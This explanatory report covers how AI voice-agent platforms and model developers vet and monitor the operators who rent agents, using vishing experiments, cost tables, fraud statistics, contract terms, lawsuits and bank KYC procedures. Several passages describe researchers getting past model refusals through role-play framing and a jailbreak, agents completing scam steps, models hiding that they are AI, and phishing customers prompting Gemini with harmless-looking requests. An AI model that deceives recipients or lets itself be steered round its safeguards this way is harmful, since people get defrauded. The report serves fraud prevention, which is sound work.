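# How AI agent and voice platforms vet and monitor their business customers for misuse

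## How AI agent platforms are rented and how operators misuse them

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that holds a conversation and takes actions, such as looking up an order or booking an appointment. AI agent platforms rent these agents to other businesses. A dental practice may rent one to confirm appointments by phone, a lender to remind borrowers that a payment is due, and a shop to answer customers' text messages. The business that rents the agent is the operator. It writes the agent's instructions, supplies the phone numbers and sets the goal of each conversation. The recipient, the person the agent calls or texts, usually has no contract with the platform and may not know that the platform exists.

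Some operators rent agents to defraud the people they contact. An agent that can confirm a dental appointment can also pose as a bank's fraud department, and a single account can run many conversations at once. Banks have long faced a similar problem because criminals need bank accounts too, and platforms have adopted the banks' term for checking customers, know-your-customer (KYC). KYC means establishing who a customer is and why it wants the service, both before and during the relationship.

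### From the model developer to the recipient

A call made by an AI agent involves several companies. The model developer runs the language model. The platform, which is sometimes the same company, turns the model into an agent and rents it out. The operator gives the agent its task. A phone company, or carrier, connects the call to the recipient, often through other carriers. Each company can see and stop a different part of this process.

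| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The instructions, the conversation as text, the model's replies | The platform's access to the model, or one operator's if the platform passes on an identifier for each |
| Platform | The operator's account and payment details, its instructions, the numbers it calls, the transcripts, the volume of calls | One agent, one campaign or the whole account |
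| Operator | All of its own campaign, including where the phone numbers came from and where the money goes | Its own agent |
| Carrier | The calling and called numbers, the time and length of each call | A phone number or a customer's line |
| Recipient | The number on the screen and the voice | The one call |

The table describes a platform that supplies the whole agent and keeps its records. Under zero data retention, however, a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, so it cannot later read what an agent said. Each provider also sees less when an operator buys the parts separately. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, an experimental system for vishing, or voice phishing (fraud by phone call), built this way. Its language model was rented from OpenAI, its speech recognition from Google,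 its synthetic voice from ElevenLabs, and its phone numbers from Twilio, which sells calling services to software developers. In such an arrangement, OpenAI receives the conversation as text, ElevenLabs receives only the agent's half, and Google receives only the recipient's half, while Twilio has the phone numbers and the sound but not the agent's instructions. Any of the four could interrupt the scheme by closing an account, but none would have all the evidence for doing so.

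### One call, step by step

Before a ViKing call, the person running the system enters a phone number, the recipient's name and a persona, which consists of a name, a purpose, a tone of voice and a backstory. The call then runs in a loop:

1. Twilio dials the number and opens a two-way audio stream.
2. Google's speech recognition turns the recipient's words into text and detects when the recipient has stopped talking.
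3. ViKing's software adds this text to the conversation so far and sends it, together with the persona, to the language model.
4. The model returns its reply in fragments. The software assembles them into words and forwards each word to ElevenLabs without waiting for the rest of the reply.
5. ElevenLabs returns synthetic speech, which Twilio plays to the recipient, and the loop goes back to step 2.
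6. When the model outputs an agreed closing phrase, the software hangs up.

ViKing's main weakness in 2024 was its slow replies. In a quarter of calls, its average delay before replying was more than 2.1 seconds. Recipients heard silence while they waited. ViKing also tended to talk over people who paused while spelling out a password.

Because the language model works on text, each call produces a transcript, which the platform can search if it keeps it. Honest and dishonest calls use the same technology. ViKing used identical software to play a courier asking for a delivery address and an IT specialist asking for a password, changing only the persona. To tell honest calls from dishonest ones, a platform therefore has to look at the instructions, at what the agent asks for, or at the operator.

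Agents can also use tools during a call. In a second experiment, reported in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected a voice-enabled model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to a web browser. The agent could open a page, read its code, click, fill in a field and run a script. In one test it asked for a bank customer's username and password, typed them into the bank's real website during the call, asked for the security code the bank had just sent, and transferred money. This took 26 browser actions and 183 seconds.

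ViKing can handle more calls at once by running more copies of a small program called a "worker." Each worker has its own phone number and handles one call at a time, and a master program assigns each new call to an idle worker. The whole system took about 1,000 lines of code, and an extra US number cost $1.15 a month. A hundred workers could hold a hundred conversations at once on the same few supplier accounts, as long as the suppliers allow that many.

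### Evidence that the calls deceive people

In the ViKing experiment, 240 paid volunteers from the recruitment site Prolific played the secretary of a fictional company. Each took three calls in random order, without knowing that the callers were AI. Two callers had innocent reasons for calling. The other tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login and password, or the secretary's social security number. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 60 and warned each group more strongly than the one before. Of the 240 volunteers, 124 (52%) gave the information away. The share fell from 77% (46 of 60) in the group told only to act professionally to 33% (20 of 60) in the last group, which had heard that phone fraudsters had already targeted the company.

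The secrets were fictitious and the volunteers had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably freer with the information than they would be at work. Figueiredo and colleagues also had no human callers for comparison. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to what a real campaign would achieve. The drop from 77% to 33% is more informative because all four groups shared the same artificial setting. Warnings help a good deal but still leave a third of people exposed.

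In the questionnaires, after learning that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that number. But if 82% noticed and 52% disclosed, at least a third of participants did both, though some may have disclosed before they noticed. Recognising a machine apparently offers little protection when many legitimate businesses also use machines to make calls.

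Fang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could carry out the steps of a scam that follow once the victim believes the caller. A researcher played a gullible victim, so the experiment did not measure persuasion. The team ran five scams five times each on real websites, and nine of the 25 runs (36%) succeeded. Stealing a Gmail login worked in three of five runs. The bank transfer worked once, as did a scam in which the agent posed as the tax authority to obtain gift cards. Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, which better speech recognition would probably fix.

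In both experiments, the researchers had to get around the language model's refusals. OpenAI's model refused to produce usable dialogue when the ViKing team told it outright to deceive someone, but complied once they asked it to play a character who genuinely needed the information. GPT-4o refused to handle passwords until Fang and colleagues used a standard jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's safeguards. Refusals are still unreliable in later models. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports a test of nine models that operate a smartphone's apps on a user's behalf, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Most of them rarely refused harmful tasks, and they succeeded more often at ordinary-looking ones such as online fraud. This makes sense, since a request for a date of birth looks the same whether a clinic or a thief makes it, and it means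 a platform cannot rely on the model to vet its operators.

Synthetic voices have also become harder to recognise. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 scam openings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, to 22 listeners in the United States. Human speakers had recorded eight of them, and a commercial voice generator had produced the other eight from the same scripts. The listeners labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly. The researchers describe this as worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" answer as an error, which pushes the score below the 50% expected from guessing. A more reliable finding is that the listeners had almost no ability to tell the two apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "synthetic" for five of the eight human clips. The small sample and short clips make the study weak evidence about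 live conversations, in which delays and interruptions offer more clues.

The largest study so far, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, July 2026), surveyed 4,100 US adults. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam call, made by a human or with one of six AI voice systems, and then said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across all the scams, 16.5% said yes or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36.1%, for a call from a "sister in distress" in a cloned voice (synthetic speech imitating a particular person). It was 32.6% for a human voice asking for a donation, so a good story accounts for much of the effect. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than anything else measured, whether or not the listener thought the voice was AI.

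Participants in that study identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, which looks far better than Bhatti and colleagues' result. But *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's own summary, reports that participants recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. They had become suspicious of every caller. Participants who often used AI were no better at spotting synthetic voices than those who never used it.

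These are answers to a questionnaire about a hypothetical call, and "unsure" counts as compliance, so the compliance rate for real calls is probably lower. But a fraudster doesn't need a high compliance rate if calls are cheap.

Many platforms also send written messages, which show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 101 participants. In it, 54% of recipients clicked the link in a personalised email written entirely by AI. Emails by human experts did equally well, and a control group clicked 12% of the time. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines slower scams, which build trust over days. Volunteers chatted for a week with one human and one AI partner, both following an agenda drawn from romance scammers' playbooks. One sentence in the prompt was enough to make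 the models hide that they were AI. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, reported that participants in a simulated scam of this type trusted the chatbot more than the human and were more likely to do what it asked.

It is harder to establish which tools criminals actually use, and they may be less advanced than those researchers have tested. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) recounts an August 2026 talk by Eric Huber, who works on disrupting fraud at TD Bank. Huber showed software that drafts replies, translates and clones voices for workers in scam compounds, many of them trafficking victims. He said these tools make human scammers more productive but do not run scams by themselves. This is a second-hand account of one investigator's view, but it is a reason not to assume that fully automated calls already make up a large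 share of phone fraud.

### What 100,000 calls cost

The ViKing team published enough detail to estimate the cost of a large campaign. A scam call lasted 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 cents, or about 21 cents a minute. These prices date from early 2024 and may have changed since.

| Component | Cost per call | Cost of 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice | 27.7 cents | $27,700 |
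| Language model | 6.5 cents | $6,500 |
| Phone line | 3.2 cents | $3,200 |
| Speech recognition | 1.1 cents | $1,100 |
| Total | 38.5 cents | $38,500 |

Human callers would need to talk for about 3,040 hours to hold 100,000 conversations of 109 seconds. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that would cost roughly $45,500, or about twice as much if callers spend half of their paid time dialling and waiting. AI and human callers cost the same at a wage of about $12.70 per hour of talk. At 2024 prices, AI was therefore cheaper than callers on ordinary US wages, but not than callers in a low-wage country, let alone people working under coercion.

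The bigger difference is in staffing. A hundred ViKing workers could complete the 3,040 hours of work in a little over 30 hours, for an extra $115 in phone numbers for the month. An operator using people would have to find and train a hundred of them, and trust them to keep quiet.

The 2026 estimates in Heiding and colleagues' survey study are consistent with this. They calculated that phone fraud by human callers at US wages loses $27 an hour. With three of the six AI voice systems it also lost money, and with the other three (Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs) it earned $1 to $3 an hour. They estimated that building such a system would cost about $16,120, which a single line would take 226 to 655 days of non-stop calling to earn back. With 100 lines, the payback time falls to between two and seven days, provided that each line earns as much as the first and no supplier closes the account. Because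 margins are thin, a platform may be able to make the fraud unprofitable by forcing the fraudster to start again every few days with a new account, a new identity or a lower limit on calls.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online fraud from the US public. Its report for 2025 was the first to have a separate section on AI (IC3, 2026). According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. These complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

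The FBI's $893 million total counts complaints that refer to AI, so it misses victims who mistook a synthetic voice for a human one. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI acknowledges the figure may be too low. It could also be too high, since the survey participants' mistaking human voices for AI suggests that some victims will wrongly blame AI. Investment scams, which often run for weeks over social media and messaging apps, account for $632 million of the total. The total does not show how much money people lost to phone calls by AI agents, or how often fraudsters rented their tools from a commercial platform.

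The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count based on how scammers reached people and whom they pretended to be. It recorded $15.9 billion in reported losses for 2025, which an FTC official acknowledged was a fraction of the real losses in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC attributed $3.5 billion of this to impostors, who pose as a bank, a business or an official. This category is the closest to the scams in the experiments, but it covers texts, emails and social media as well as calls, and it does not separate human from AI callers. Scammers most often made contact by text message in 2025, while social media led to the largest losses, as PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reported. Phone calls ranked second by number of reports in the FTC's data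 for 2024. Official statistics therefore show that fraud by phone and message is a large problem and that AI plays some part in it, but nobody has measured how large a part rented agents play.

### Three kinds of misuse

Misuse of a platform can come from a fraudulent operator, a criminal who has taken over an honest operator's account, or a real business that calls people unlawfully. A check that catches one of these can easily miss the others.

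A fraudulent operator opens its account in order to deceive. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes p1bot, a service discovered by the security company Mirage Security. Customers signed up through the messaging app Telegram and paid $399 a month in cryptocurrency for a web page that let them call people from a faked number, play AI voice messages that claimed to come from the victim's bank, and record the keys the victim pressed. The voices came from ElevenLabs, through accounts belonging to p1bot. Customers therefore didn't have to build a calling system themselves, and ElevenLabs had no direct dealings with most of the people using its voices through p1bot. After Mirage Security reported the service, ElevenLabs investigated the accounts and took action. A platform that asks who its customer is and what the customer sells has a chance of refusing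 such an account at the start, if it can detect false answers.

When a criminal steals an honest operator's password or access key, those questions are useless because the platform's file accurately describes a real business that has done nothing wrong. The account's behaviour changes, though, and it may suddenly call new countries, use new scripts or place many times its usual number of calls. Closing the account stops the fraud but also cuts off a business that is a victim of it.

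In the third kind of misuse, a company with a real name and a real product rents an agent to call people who never agreed to sales calls, or who have put their numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, the US list of people who do not want such calls. Complaints about unwanted calls rose in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), although fraudsters also call numbers on the registry and account for some of those complaints. The company would pass an identity check, and its agent's script might be entirely truthful. To find the problem, a platform has to ask where the phone numbers came from and whether the people being called gave their consent, and usually only the operator knows.

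## What a contract with an operator can and cannot do

A platform's right to ask an operator where it got its phone numbers normally comes from the contract between them. The operator usually accepts standard terms when it opens its account, often by clicking a button. These terms list banned uses, commit the operator to obeying the law, and set out what the platform may do if the operator breaches them.

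### The usual terms

Vapi, a US company, rents out software for building and running voice agents. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid operators to create agents "for any illegal purpose", to "pretend to be someone else" or to misstate their links with another organisation. An agent posing as a bank's fraud department would break all three rules. Operators must also register with true information and keep it up to date.

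A ban on illegal use already covers unlawful sales calls, but some companies spell out the operator's duties. Smallest AI, another voice-agent platform, has separate *TCPA compliance* terms, named for the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the US law on automated calls. Operators must tell recipients that the voice is artificial when the law requires it, and they are "solely responsible" for getting consent to record the call. Twilio's *Voice Services Policy* (2024) requires customers to get a recipient's prior consent to telemarketing calls, as the law demands. These clauses put the duty on the party that chose the recipients, but the platform can't tell from them whether the operator actually has the promised consent.

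When a platform runs on another company's model, that company's rules also apply to the platform's operators. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its Claude models, bind both the customer and the customer's users to Anthropic's usage policy and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. A platform built on Claude therefore has to hold its operators to Anthropic's rules as well as its own. Vapi's terms similarly require an operator to accept and obey a model developer's rules if it connects its own account with that developer or picks it as an option from Vapi's list.

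Many business contracts include an audit right that lets the supplier inspect the customer's records. Anthropic's terms are lighter, requiring the customer to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service. This would entitle Anthropic to ask a platform suspected of misuse what its agents do, but the platform itself would supply the answer.

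An indemnity is a customer's promise to pay if someone else sues the supplier over what the customer did. Anthropic's customers must cover claims that arise from their inputs or from use that violates the usage policy, with no upper limit. Most other liability under the contract is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At ViKing's 2024 prices, the language model for 100,000 scam calls cost $6,500. If the indemnity were capped the same way, a model developer could recover at most $6,500 from the customer who made those calls, however much the recipients lost and sued for.

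Anthropic may also suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for losses in the meantime.

### Stricter terms for a riskier service

OpenAI asks for more from companies that join its programme for cybersecurity work, which gives vetted customers access to its most capable models. The extra terms appear in English on the Lithuanian version of the application page, OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui* ("request trusted access for cybersecurity"). A customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects that anyone, including its own staff, is using the access for an unapproved purpose. The customer's indemnity is uncapped, because the limits on liability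 in the main agreement do not apply to these terms. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion".

| Term | Vapi | Anthropic | OpenAI, cybersecurity programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the customer | Registration details must be true and current | Customer must answer reasonable requests to verify identity and use | Application must be correct "in all respects"; a false answer is a material breach |
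| Passing access on | Own use only; no renting or reselling | Customer may serve its own users; resale needs approval | Customer's own staff only, unless OpenAI agrees in writing |
| Duty to report | Unauthorised use of the account | A compromised account | Unauthorised access and any unapproved use |
| Indemnity | Claims arising from outside AI services the operator selects or connects | Claims over inputs and prohibited use; no cap | Claims over use that breaks the programme's terms; no cap |
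| Standard for acting | Vapi decides "reasonably" and "in good faith" whether a customer broke the rules | Reasonable belief | OpenAI's sole discretion |

OpenAI's rule on false answers lets it end the relationship with an applicant who invents an office address or hides a change of business, without having to show that the applicant attacked anyone. Even with this strict contract, OpenAI also checks applicants' government identity documents, so it does not rely only on their honesty. It acknowledges that the programme's safeguards will not prevent all misuse.

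### What the terms achieve

The most practical benefit is speed, because the right to suspend on reasonable belief lets a supplier act on the first day, before it has proof that would satisfy a court. Ending a contract in the ordinary way takes longer. Anthropic's terms require the company to give 30 days' notice to end a contract without a reason, and they give a customer 30 days to fix a material breach. A campaign of 100,000 scam calls can be over in less than two days, so a supplier that had to wait out the notice period would close the account weeks too late.

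The terms also give the platform grounds to sue. Proving that an operator committed fraud requires evidence of intent, which the platform may not have. It may still be able to show that the operator gave a false company name or resold its access, either of which would breach Vapi's terms.

Contracts probably have the most influence on real businesses. For example, a lender might rent an agent to call people who never agreed to sales calls. The lender has a bank account, a licence and a reputation to lose, and under an uncapped indemnity it may have to pay the platform's legal bills and damages as well as its own. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to ask, before the first call, where the phone numbers came from. This reasoning is based on incentives rather than a measured effect, but it applies to the kind of misuse that identity checks miss.

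### Operators with nothing to lose

A fraudulent operator can accept every clause above without changing its plans. It breaks the promise to register truthfully when it gives false details at registration, but the platform has to discover the lie by other means. Even after closing the account, the platform may not know who was behind it, and so may not recognize the same operator if it registers again.

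An uncapped indemnity is worth no more than the operator can pay. A shell company that forwards victims' money the same day it arrives has little left for a platform to collect.

Enforcing a contract costs more when the operator is abroad. Under Anthropic's terms, a dispute starts with 45 days of informal talks and then goes to arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and San Francisco for everyone else. Either side may skip these steps and ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. To collect money from an operator abroad, a platform that wins generally has to find the operator's assets and persuade a local court to enforce the award. Few platforms would do this over an account that paid them a few thousand dollars.

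### The call centre that used Voiso

Voiso sells call-centre software to businesses. 404 Media's *‘AI Call Center Software’ Is Powering a Scam Call Center* reported that the news site had obtained internal data from a scam call centre, which showed that the scammers ran their operation on Voiso.

The Frank on Fraud blog post *Scammers Exploit AI Call Center Software To Scale Up* summarises the data. The scammers made more than 80,000 calls over 18 months to countries including the UK, Canada and Australia. They targeted people who had already lost money to fraud, posing in one call as "International Fraud Watch", a name the UK's financial regulator had already warned the public about. One elderly man lost £20,000. The scammers called another person more than 24 times in two weeks, and that person answered every time.

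The data did not show that AI did any of this. Voiso's product includes an "AI Dialer" and a feature that detects when a call has gone to voicemail, but 404 Media wrote that it was unclear whether the scammers used those features. Frank on Fraud states that they did, but 404 Media had the data, so its more cautious account is the better one to rely on. In the recordings described, human scammers talk, sometimes for half an hour.

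Voiso's terms prohibited fraud the whole time. According to Frank on Fraud, the company blocked the account after the story broke. Voiso told 404 Media that it had "proactive and reactive measures" against misuse and a team using advanced monitoring tools. Either those tools did not flag this account or nobody acted on the flag in time. The volume may not have stood out, since 80,000 calls in 18 months is about 200 per working day, which an ordinary sales team could make. Two dozen calls to one person in a fortnight, or a caller using a name from a regulator's warning, would have been better clues. Voiso could use the contract to cut off the account once a journalist had supplied the facts, but the contract included no way for Voiso to discover them.

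### Google's suit against the Outsider Enterprise

Outsider is a phishing kit, which criminals use to lure people to fake websites and steal their passwords and card numbers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that customers could rent it through Telegram for as little as $88 a week, with more than 290 templates imitating real organisations' websites. Different groups supplied the software, the lists of targets, the bulk text messages and a way to launder the proceeds, and Google calls the whole network the "Outsider Enterprise".

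The kit's makers also taught customers to get website code from AI tools, including Google's Gemini. The prompts were worded as ordinary programming requests for the code of a "gift redemption page". Nothing in such a request visibly breaks a usage policy. The page becomes fraudulent when the customer loads it into Outsider and texts the link to strangers, and Gemini receives no information about either step. These customers used Gemini directly rather than renting an agent from a platform, but the supplier faces the same problem.

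Google sued on 12 June 2026 in federal court in Manhattan. *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit* (Brittain, 2026) reported that the complaint describes the defendants as anonymous cybercriminals based in China. Google does not know their real names, according to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*, so the suit lists 25 "Does", the placeholder US courts use for unknown people.

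Yona's *Google Turns To RICO in Battle Against 'Outsider Enterprise' Cybercriminals* lists Google's claims. Two of them, conspiracy and racketeering through repeated wire fraud, fall under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against organised crime that also allows private lawsuits. The others are trademark infringement, unfair competition and false advertising. Google asked for damages, a temporary restraining order (an emergency order that lasts until the court can hold a full hearing) and longer-lasting injunctions.

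Yona's list does not include breach of contract, perhaps because a contract claim works only against people who accepted Google's terms, while racketeering and trademark claims also work against the developers and spammers who may never have opened a Gemini account.

Google (2023) sued two named men in California for breach of contract, among other claims, over thousands of false copyright notices meant to remove competitors' pages from its search results. Slashdot's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who 'Weaponized' DMCA Takedowns* reports that neither man appeared in court and Google won by default. The judgment forbids them to send false notices or open new Google accounts, but Google still has to recognise them if they come back under other names.

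The journalist Roy Denish reported that Judge Victor Marrero granted the temporary restraining order in the Outsider case. On 26 June the court went further and barred the network's members from using Gemini or other AI tools for text-message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Google's requests for damages and a permanent injunction were still pending then.

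An order of this kind is unlikely to change the behaviour of anonymous people in China, but companies in the United States obey it. In Google's earlier suit against Lighthouse, a similar phishing service, Google's lawyer told the judge at a November 2025 hearing that Google had not been in touch with any of the defendants, apart from serving the court papers (Inner City Press, 2025). Yet Google had already used the restraining order to take down two servers and 2,100 of about 2,500 domains, because it could serve the order on the registrars that manage domain names. Google said the order effectively shut Lighthouse down within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring*. A foreign address need not prevent such orders. *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight* (Brush, 2026) reports that a Manhattan judge ruled in another phishing case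 that Google had properly served defendants in China by electronic means.

An indemnity from a network like Outsider would probably be worth little. The FBI ran its own operation alongside the Outsider suit and seized domains, an online shop and about $100,000 from the network's payment wallets, according to CyberScoop, which also reported estimated losses of $1.9 billion since July 2023. The seizure comes to roughly $1 for every $19,000 lost, though the wallets probably held subscription fees rather than the money that Outsider's customers stole.

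"Litigation alone won't end this," Google wrote of its lawsuit in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*. The security expert Bruce Schneier supported the suit in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, but was not sure it would have any effect. Outside court, Google found and blocked Google Drive accounts in which the network had stored stolen data, as the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) reported. Yona notes that Google also added safeguards and detection systems to Gemini.

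### Monitoring depends on the contract

A platform still needs the contract, because it is the legal basis for most of what the platform does instead of suing. Without a clause that allows it to examine conversations, a platform that reads transcripts may be breaching its customer's confidence. Without a suspension clause, it may owe damages to an operator it cuts off on suspicion. On this view, the contract's purpose is to authorise the people and software that catch criminals, rather than to deter them.

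The argument is sound, but it only helps a platform whose contract grants the powers it needs, and some terms restrict them. When an operator turns on zero data retention, Vapi keeps no transcript, audio or log after the call. Vapi's clause on using customers' content lists two purposes, running the service and improving its performance. Looking for fraud might count as running the service, but a platform that plans to do it would be safer saying so in its contract.

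Anthropic treats its customers' prompts and outputs as confidential and may use them only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract. Checking for violations arguably qualifies, since Anthropic has a right to suspend customers for them. The terms restrict sharing more tightly, allowing disclosure to staff and advisers who need the information, or when the law or a court requires it. A developer that finds a scam script can close the account, but these terms alone would not let it send the script to other platforms the scammer is likely to try.

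The terms that fraudsters ignore also burden honest operators. Suppose a criminal steals a clinic's access key and uses it to make scam calls. Under Anthropic's terms, the clinic is responsible for all activity under its account, and if Anthropic suspends it, the clinic can't claim compensation for lost appointments. Vapi's terms likewise make the customer responsible for charges incurred through its login, "with or without" its knowledge. Unlike a fraudster, the clinic can't avoid those charges by opening another account under a new name.

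## Verifying who an operator is and what business it runs

Know-your-customer checks help a platform recognise a fraudster who comes back under a new name. Checks that also cover what the business does can expose a real company that plans to call people without their consent.

US bank rules are the usual model for verifying business customers. They apply to banks, credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and futures firms, but not to companies that rent out AI agents, so those companies can choose the steps that suit their own risks.

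### The bank procedure, step by step

The steps come from two federal regulations, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* and eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations). FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explain the rules on owners and on continuing checks. FinCEN is the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and CDD stands for customer due diligence. When a company applies for an account, the bank goes through seven steps:

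1. It collects the company's name, a physical address and an identification number before opening the account. For a US company the number is its taxpayer number. An individual customer also gives a date of birth. A foreign business that has no number must show other government papers proving that it exists.
2. It checks these details against documents, such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence, or against outside sources, such as a public database or a reference from another bank. It may finish this within a reasonable time after the account opens.
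3. It identifies the beneficial owners, meaning everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. It takes each one's name, date of birth, address and identification number.
4. It compares the customer with federal lists of known or suspected terrorists. Separate sanctions laws forbid all US businesses, including AI platforms, to deal with people on the Treasury's sanctions lists.
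5. It establishes the nature and purpose of the relationship, so that it can later judge whether the account's activity fits.
6. It keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its notes on how it verified them for five years after making them.
7. It monitors the account, and checks the owners again if it learns of facts that cast doubt on what it was told.

If the bank still cannot form a reasonable belief about who the customer is, its written procedures must cover when to refuse the account, when to close it and when to report the customer to the authorities.

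FinCEN illustrates the ownership step with a company that has four indirect owners. Allan owns 30% through Company A. Betty owns 20% through Company A and 16⅔% through Company B, for a total of 36⅔%. Carl and Diane each own 16⅔% through Company B. The bank must identify Allan and Betty, but not Carl or Diane. A company owned by five partners with 20% each would only have to list the person who runs it on the form.

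The bank has to verify that each named owner is a real person, and a photocopy of a driving licence can be enough. It does not have to verify that the named owners own the company, and may rely on what the person opening the account says unless it knows of a reason to doubt it. Customers may not name a nominee, someone who lends a name to hide the real owner, but FinCEN makes the customer responsible for obeying that rule. Bank KYC therefore relies on the customer's honesty about ownership, as a platform's contract does.

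The United States has also given up most of a register of company owners that could have helped check the answers. AI platforms could not have searched it, because it was open only to authorities and, with the customer's consent, to financial institutions. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz) reports that a final rule of August 2026 ended US companies' duty to tell the Treasury who owns them. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report. The Treasury will delete the data it already holds on US persons, according to *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (Aschettino). Platforms can search state company registers, but these often list only an agent's name and address.

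Banks used to have to repeat the ownership check whenever a company opened another account. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) lifted that duty in February, and a rule proposed in November would make the change permanent. The law firm WilmerHale welcomed the change in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), saying that asking the same customer for the same information has "little value" and annoys customers. The same reasoning suits a platform, which has reason to check a clinic again if its agent starts selling loans, but not if the clinic only adds a second appointment agent.

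### What AI developers and voice platforms ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both verify some of their business customers. Their requirements overlap with the bank rules but leave out the owners.

| | US bank rules | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company details | Name, physical address, taxpayer or other official number | Legal name, address, contact details; official number if requested | Legal name, address, registration number |
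| Owners | Everyone with 25% or more, plus one person in control | Not listed | Not listed |
| Photo ID | One possible proof among several; copies allowed for owners | Original physical ID where identity verification applies; selfie if requested | Original physical ID; possibly a live selfie |
| Purpose | Bank must understand it | Activities or intended use | Not listed |
| After a failed check | Bank follows its written procedure | Existing access continues | Several attempts, then a help form |

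OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes business verification, which checks the company, and identity verification, which checks a person acting for it. A product may require either or both. For business verification, OpenAI may compare the company's answers with official registration or tax records and screen the company for risk.

One person's ID can verify only one account or organisation, and someone who tries to verify several may lose access. The original rule, as Singh reported in Business Standard in April 2025, let an ID verify one organisation every 90 days. Under the present rule, a fraudster who wants ten verified organisations needs ten people with IDs. The rule also restricts honest people, such as a consultant who sets up accounts for several clients or the owner of two small companies.

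The check has a large gap, though. A customer who fails it keeps whatever access OpenAI already allowed, because verification only unlocks certain products, models and features. Phone fraud does not need the newest model. In the ViKing experiment, models from early 2024 deceived half the volunteers.

Reports differ on whether Anthropic's checks cover businesses. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short blog item, stated that the new rules did not apply to corporate clients or to users of the API, which lets software access the model. The Miami Herald quoted an Anthropic employee who said the change affected only a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, but the newspaper noted that Anthropic's own wording was broader.

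Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* announces "identity and business verification for a few use cases" and lists what someone acting for an organisation must supply. It exempts no type of customer. Anthropic may prompt a customer to verify when they open certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. It can therefore check business customers, but it does not verify every one. The blog item probably reported an exemption because it was describing a change to the terms for personal accounts.

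These checks apply to the developer's direct customer. If a platform builds its agents on Claude and rents them to 500 operators, Anthropic's customer is the platform. The verification page doesn't provide for checking those operators, so checking them is the platform's job.

Voice-agent platforms can open an account with very little information about the operator. Vapi's terms make the operator responsible for the accuracy of its registration details. An operator that brings its own phone line may also be checked by the phone provider. Twilio, for instance, has asked for a company's legal name, address, registration number and website, and for a representative authorised to act for it. The platform that runs the agent may not have this information.

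### Why a name and an address are not enough

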